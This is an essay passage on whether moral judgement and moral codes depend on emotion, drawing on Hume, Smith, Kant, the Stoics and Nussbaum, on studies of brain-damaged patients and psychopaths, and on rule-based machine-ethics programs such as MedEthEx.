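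For some of the tasks in these studies, it is easy to think of a substitute for emotion. A program choosing a restaurant can compare a fixed number, or take the best one it has found after ten minutes. EVR could probably have understood such a rule and even recommended it to a friend, but he apparently lacked whatever gets a person to follow it. A programmer can supply that by writing the rule into the program instead of just telling the program about it. The same approach works for a rule to abandon a deck of cards once its losses exceed its winnings.

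It would be harder to replace whatever makes a person care more about the food than the seating plan. A program that gives each a fixed weight will choose quickly and consistently, but somebody has to set the weights. In healthy people, emotions seem to supply some of them. MJ's success has the same limit, because the experimenters had already decided that only pounds counted.

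## Whether a moral code can do without emotion

When a program picks restaurants by fixed weights, a person has to decide how much the food matters. Similarly, a machine might follow a moral code perfectly and feel nothing, even though the people who wrote the code did so out of pity. Emotion can enter a value system in at least four places, and removing it from one doesn't always remove it from the others.

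### Four places for emotion in one rule

Suppose a hospital has one free bed in intensive care and several patients who need it. The hospital's rule is to give the bed to the patient whose chance of survival would rise most. Amir has a 20% chance of surviving on an ordinary ward and would have a 70% chance in intensive care, a gain of 50 points. Bea's chance would rise from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30. Amir therefore has priority over Bea, even though she would be more likely to survive in intensive care.

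Emotion may explain where the rule came from. Perhaps beds used to go to the patients whose families complained loudest, until a man died in a corridor and the managers felt ashamed. But another hospital could copy the rule word for word and use it without knowing about their shame, and a program could apply it too.

Emotion also helps people notice that a situation matters. The rule ranks only the patients on the list, and somebody has to put them there. A nurse may hear something in a man's voice that alarms her and go back to check his breathing. Oxygen monitors could detect many such patients, and might catch some she would miss, but they detect only what their designers thought to measure. Without her alarm or a good substitute, the same rule would sometimes send the bed to the wrong person.

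The staff then have to follow the rule. A doctor whose brother is second on the list for a bed may leave him there because she would be ashamed to move him up, while a colleague may obey only for fear of losing his job. A computer that assigns the beds needs neither feeling. The rule can work without these motives as long as something else gets people, or the machine, to follow it.

Finally, a rule can be about emotion. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that, among dying patients, a private room goes to the one whose suffering it would relieve most. A program that had never suffered could apply this rule using pain scores and nurses' reports, much as a deaf official can enforce a noise limit with a meter. But if the patients felt nothing, this rule would never apply. The original rule about survival would still apply, even to philosophical Vulcans, although people might disagree about why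 their survival mattered.

### Approval and the impartial spectator

Sentimentalists think that morality depends on feeling in a deeper way than the managers' shame suggests. The best known of them, Hume, defined virtue by the approval it produces in a spectator. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought this approval reveals virtue only when people consider someone's character from an unbiased point of view. So a man who hates his rival's courage because it led to his own defeat in battle isn't yet making a moral judgement.

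According to Millican, Hume also concluded that the qualities we approve of are all useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others. He used this standard to reject the common view that celibacy, fasting and self-denial are virtues, and classed them as vices. An observer without feelings could learn and apply this standard. But on Hume's account, usefulness would not be a virtue if nobody cared about people's happiness.

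Adam Smith, Hume's friend, described the unbiased point of view more fully in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man expresses his sorrow and then sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting all those people die to save his finger. Smith thought benevolence was too weak to explain this. He credited reason and conscience, which he pictured as an impartial spectator inside the man, reminding him that he is only one person among many.

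Smith's spectator judges by feeling, approving of a motive when he can share it. A purely logical agent might predict his verdicts, as Pigden's Martian anthropologist could predict human approval, but it couldn't judge in his place.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* points out that the name covers several independent claims. For example, emotions might explain why people make the moral judgements they do without helping to justify them. The hospital managers could admit that shame led them to write their rule and still defend it purely by the number of lives it saves.

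### When sympathy picks the wrong patient

In September 2015, newspapers printed photographs of a drowned Syrian refugee boy on a Turkish beach. Kauppinen (2016), in *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, recalls that many people apparently came to believe only then that Europe had a duty to help, although the crisis had begun much earlier. He had a son of about the same age and couldn't help thinking that it might have been his son. In cases like this, emotion seems to show people the importance of facts already available to them.

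It can also mislead them. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues (1995) tested this with a waiting list much like the hospital's. Students heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness, who was waiting for a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. Of the students asked to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective.

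Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much they improve everyone's lives in total, have long wanted to use calculation to correct sympathy. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that it makes no moral difference whether a child in need is ten yards away or on another continent. Calculation would help Sheri's rivals, because it would count the children whom the students hadn't heard. But it can't establish that a child's discomfort should count at all. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought reason could go further, because he found it self-evident that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. If he was right, reason can grasp this moral truth, but denying it still isn't a contradiction.

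In *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment* (2013), Kauppinen answers the charge that empathy is partial by defending a regulated kind of empathy. A student could imagine the feelings of the other children on the list as well as Sheri's, which would probably reduce the unfairness when the list is short. If the list had 400 names, nobody could imagine each child's feelings equally vividly, and a calculation would be fairer.

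### Kant on duty and respect

Kant thought that sympathy could not give an action moral worth, however much good the action did. In the *Groundwork*, he describes a man who has always enjoyed helping people. Grief then takes away his sympathy, but he makes himself help somebody because it is his duty. Kant says that this is the first time his action has genuine moral worth. Kant would have approved of Ruth, who drove her colleague to the airport at five in the morning without feeling any warmth towards him.

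Kant did give one feeling an important role. He thought that recognising the moral law humbles people's self-conceit and produces respect. He contrasted respect with feelings such as fear, which come from outside influences. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he added that a being with no capacity for feeling would have no respect for the law, because nothing in it would resist the law. So respect belongs to creatures who are tempted to make exceptions for themselves, and other kinds of beings could follow a moral code without it.

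In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that a human being with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead. He also advised people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the painful sympathy they feel there helps move them to act when the thought of duty alone might not. Kant therefore wanted people to have feelings that would help them notice suffering and act on it, but he denied that those feelings make helping right.

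A purely logical agent might look like Kant's being without feeling, but reason as Kant understands it also supplies the moral law, which logic alone does not. Kant seems to have doubted at times that a being without feeling would act. In a lecture Chalmers quotes, Kant describes rational beings with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure as moved by nothing.

### Stoic calm and Nussbaum's grief

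The ancient Stoics come closest to the Vulcan ideal. They held that a passion is, or depends on, a false judgement. A woman who is terrified of losing her job, for example, judges that losing it would be a genuine evil. But the Stoics thought that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. Jobs, health and even life are "indifferent", although it is usually reasonable to prefer having them. On their view, her terror would disappear once she truly believed this.

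This differs from repressing emotion, as the Vulcans of *Star Trek* do. A Stoic who hides his fear still has the false belief behind it. The Stoics also allowed for involuntary reactions. Seneca said that even a wise man may turn pale at a sudden danger, and that this is not yet fear because he hasn't accepted that the danger is an evil.

The Stoics thought a perfectly wise person would still have three "good feelings" based on true judgements: joy in what is really good, a reasonable wish for it, and caution about doing wrong. These are the counterparts of pleasure, desire and fear. Distress has no good counterpart because, in their view, nothing truly bad can happen to a person whose virtue is complete. A Stoic doctor could therefore follow the hospital's rule with great care, prefer that Amir live, and feel no grief if he died.

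Martha Nussbaum, in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), agrees with the Stoics that emotions are judgements of value but rejects their view that these judgements are generally false. On her account, her grief at her mother's death was a judgement that someone of enormous importance in her life was gone. To remove the grief completely, she would have had to stop believing either that her mother was dead or that her mother mattered so much.

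If Nussbaum is right, some values can't exist without emotion, because having the emotion is part of holding the value. This doesn't obviously rule out machines having such values, since she thinks no particular bodily feeling is essential to grief. A machine that judged its own projects or companions to be that important would have emotions by her definition, whether or not it felt anything. The question would then be whether a machine could make such judgements, which takes more than storing the sentence "my mother mattered".

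Fear of flying is a difficulty for Nussbaum's theory. A nervous passenger may sincerely judge that the plane is safe and still grip the armrests. She can say that he holds two conflicting judgements, one of which he acquired long ago and hasn't managed to lose. This is possible, but the passenger would usually deny believing that the plane is about to crash, and his fear is the only evidence that he believes it.

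Her theory also allows for values without emotion. She describes emotions as concerning things that matter to how well a person's own life goes and that the person can't fully control. The managers' view that the bed should go to whoever would benefit most need not be about their own lives, and they could still hold it if they gave up every attachment to particular patients.

### Moral dilemmas after brain damage

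If emotion shapes moral judgement, people who have lost some of their emotional capacity should judge differently. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They gave 50 short scenarios to six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 healthy people. The six with vmPFC damage had generally normal intelligence and knew the usual moral rules, but most showed severely reduced empathy, guilt and embarrassment.

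The groups gave similar answers in 18 scenarios with no moral element and in 11 "impersonal" ones, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They differed in some of the 21 "personal" scenarios, in which someone does direct harm, for example by pushing a man off a bridge to stop the boxcar. In 13 hard personal scenarios, the odds that a vmPFC patient would agree to the harm were 4.7 times those for a healthy person. If healthy people agreed 40% of the time, the patients would agree about 76% of the time.

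The other eight personal scenarios were easier. One was about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and every vmPFC patient refused, as healthy people did. The patients had evidently kept their moral code. Koenigs and colleagues suggest they relied on explicit rules against harming people and for saving as many as possible. These rules conflict in the hard cases, and the patients lacked the aversion that normally counts against killing somebody with one's own hands.

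Other findings fit this explanation. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more during such dilemmas are less likely to endorse harm, while vmPFC patients don't show this reaction before endorsing harm. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the reverse pattern in people with damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. These patients approved of sacrificing one person for several less often than healthy people did, and became more emotionally aroused.

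But a general loss of emotion can't fully explain the effects of vmPFC damage. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that vmPFC patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people, although taking the money would have left them better off. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. Hu and Jiang (2014) suggest in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* that the region helps to regulate emotion, which would help explain why damage can leave a person too cold in one situation and too angry in another.

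The dilemma study also had only six patients, and their difference from healthy people in the hard cases barely reached statistical significance. Its questions began "Would you…?", so they were about what people would do, not whether it would be right. People's answers to those two questions can differ. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do in a dilemma, but not in what they judged acceptable.

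All six patients had suffered their damage as adults, after they had learnt right from wrong. Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. Like some patients with adult damage, they behaved badly and showed little guilt, but they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. This suggests that a person may need certain emotional capacities to acquire a moral code and need them much less to keep it. Two people are very weak evidence, though, and such early damage could disrupt many kinds of learning.

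### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes shallow emotion, little empathy or guilt, dishonesty and poor self-control. According to *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, children learn that hitting is bad by associating it with the victim's distress, which they find unpleasant. A child who isn't troubled by other people's distress would miss this lesson, but might still learn that adults punish hitting, just as they punish talking in class.

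The psychologist James Blair (1995) tested whether adult psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most people think that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, which breaks a convention, would be fine if the owner allowed it, but that hitting the waiter would be wrong whatever the owner said. Even three-year-olds draw a similar distinction between talking in class and pulling someone's hair. Blair's ten psychopaths, all offenders in secure hospitals, mostly did not. Surprisingly, they treated the conventional rules as moral ones, saying that breaking them would be wrong even with permission. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed to improve their chances of release.

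Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tried to remove this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the listed acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones, so the prisoners could no longer rate everything as seriously wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, and the researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

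Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, replies that the new instructions changed the task. Blair had asked the offenders what they themselves thought was wrong. The prisoners in the later study had to work out which acts other people consider wrong, as an anthropologist might for a culture whose morality she doesn't share. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, as one would expect if they were solving a puzzle about how people use moral words. Prisoners with the emotional features of psychopathy also did somewhat worse. Levy thinks psychopaths may know the rules without believing that all of them are binding.

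A test of the purely logical agent would need his distinction, because a machine could sort acts perfectly into moral and conventional ones without treating the result as a reason to do anything. But Levy's claim about psychopaths is partly a prediction that they would reject some moral rules if researchers asked in the right way and they had nothing to gain by lying. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study in which some online workers said whether they found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in what they accept and in what they think society accepts.

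Research on psychopaths' answers to moral dilemmas is just as mixed. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, and 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning. Psychopathy therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in answers.

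Standard dilemmas also make it hard to tell why someone gives an answer. A man who agrees to push a stranger off a bridge may care a great deal about the five people he would save, or he may just not mind killing. The studies in *Beyond Trolleyology* separate these possibilities by varying both the benefits of an action and whether a moral rule forbids it. People high in psychopathy tend to be less sensitive to moral rules, and in some studies less sensitive to consequences too. They are therefore poor examples of rational utilitarians no longer confused by emotion.

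Even so, the small correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that people need normal empathy to make ordinary moral judgements. Psychopaths' behaviour is usually much further from normal than their answers to moral dilemmas. Perhaps they know what is right but aren't moved by it, as some researchers have concluded, or perhaps the tests don't detect what they lack. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* supports the second possibility. It argues that people can answer the usual dilemmas from abstract knowledge, and reports that psychopathic traits did affect judgements about frightening others.

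### Quick judgements and hidden reasoning

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that healthy people seldom reason their way to moral judgements either. In one of his studies, people read about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most said it was wrong. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled out their reasons, such as the risk of a disabled child, many still said it was wrong but admitted that they couldn't explain why. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason afterwards, mainly to justify them to others.

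He and Thalia Wheatley (2005) also used hypnosis to make people feel a flash of disgust whenever they read an arbitrary word, such as "often". Some of them then disapproved of Dan, a student who "often picks" interesting topics for discussion. One thought Dan seemed to be up to something.

The philosopher Joshua May gives reasoning a much larger part, arguing in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2019) that it is fundamental to both moral thought and action. He doubts that irrelevant feelings, like the disgust at the word "often", do much to change people's moral judgements. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) support this doubt with their analysis of the available experiments on disgust. The average effect was tiny, and it vanished once they allowed for the likelihood that journals had mainly published experiments that found an effect.

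May also points out that a judgement can be quick without being emotional. Suppose Grace puts white powder from a jar marked "sugar" into a friend's coffee, and it turns out to be poison. Readers see almost at once that she is much less to blame than someone who knew it was poison. This looks like fast reasoning, because they have taken account of what Grace believed. According to a review of hippocampal and vmPFC damage, people with vmPFC damage tend to neglect intentions and judge by the outcome. So their unusual moral judgements may not come only from missing feelings.

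In *What Is Sentimentalism?*, Kauppinen accepts that many claims about the influence of emotion on moral judgement are exaggerated. But he thinks May's evidence does not refute the main arguments of philosophical sentimentalists, and that May counts too many mental processes as inference. A sentimentalist can agree that readers reason about what Grace believed, and still ask why they care whether somebody poisons a friend on purpose.

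Evidence that moral judgements always come with emotions would have limits too, because the judgements themselves might still be something else. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, examines the argument that moral judgements must consist of emotions because emotions are both necessary and sufficient for them. He concludes that the available evidence is compatible with moral judgements being beliefs. The argument also doubtfully assumes that if two things always occur together, one must consist of the other. As far as anyone knows, every vertebrate with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, but hearts do not consist of kidneys.

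### Moral codes written in logic

Engineers have built systems that apply moral codes without emotion. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should perform an action only if it can prove, in a deontic logic, that its code permits the action. One robot in their hospital example looks after a patient who needs very expensive pain medicine. Human overseers choose the robot's code. If they chose a harsh one that put savings first, the robot could prove just as rigorously that it may withhold the medicine.

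The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted a machine to find some of its principles for itself. Their program MedEthEx dealt with patients who refuse a treatment. Should the doctor or nurse accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind? The program learnt its answer roughly like this:

1. The Andersons gave it three duties from a well-known approach to medical ethics: respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good.
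2. For each option, they scored how far it satisfied or violated each duty, from +2 to −2.
3. They told it which option was right in four cases, following the judgement of ethicists.
4. The program searched for a principle that fitted all four.

It found that staff should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or seriously fail to benefit the patient. Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The nurse should try again if he refuses because of an irrational fear of medicines, but accept his decision if he refuses because of long-held religious beliefs. The Andersons report that the principle also gave the right answers in the 14 other possible cases of this kind, again by the ethicists' standard.

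The program discovered this principle without being given it, by finding what the ethicists' verdicts had in common. If the ethicists had said that doctors should overrule every patient who refuses a life-saving drug, the program would have learnt that just as readily. The choice of duties and the verdicts in the four cases were moral premises that came from people.

The program applied the principle without sympathy or any temptation to make exceptions. But a person had to notice that the man refusing the antibiotic was frightened, judge that fear was distorting his decision, and enter a lower score for autonomy. A better program might detect fear from his voice or words, but its designers would first have to decide that a frightened refusal should count for less than a calm one.
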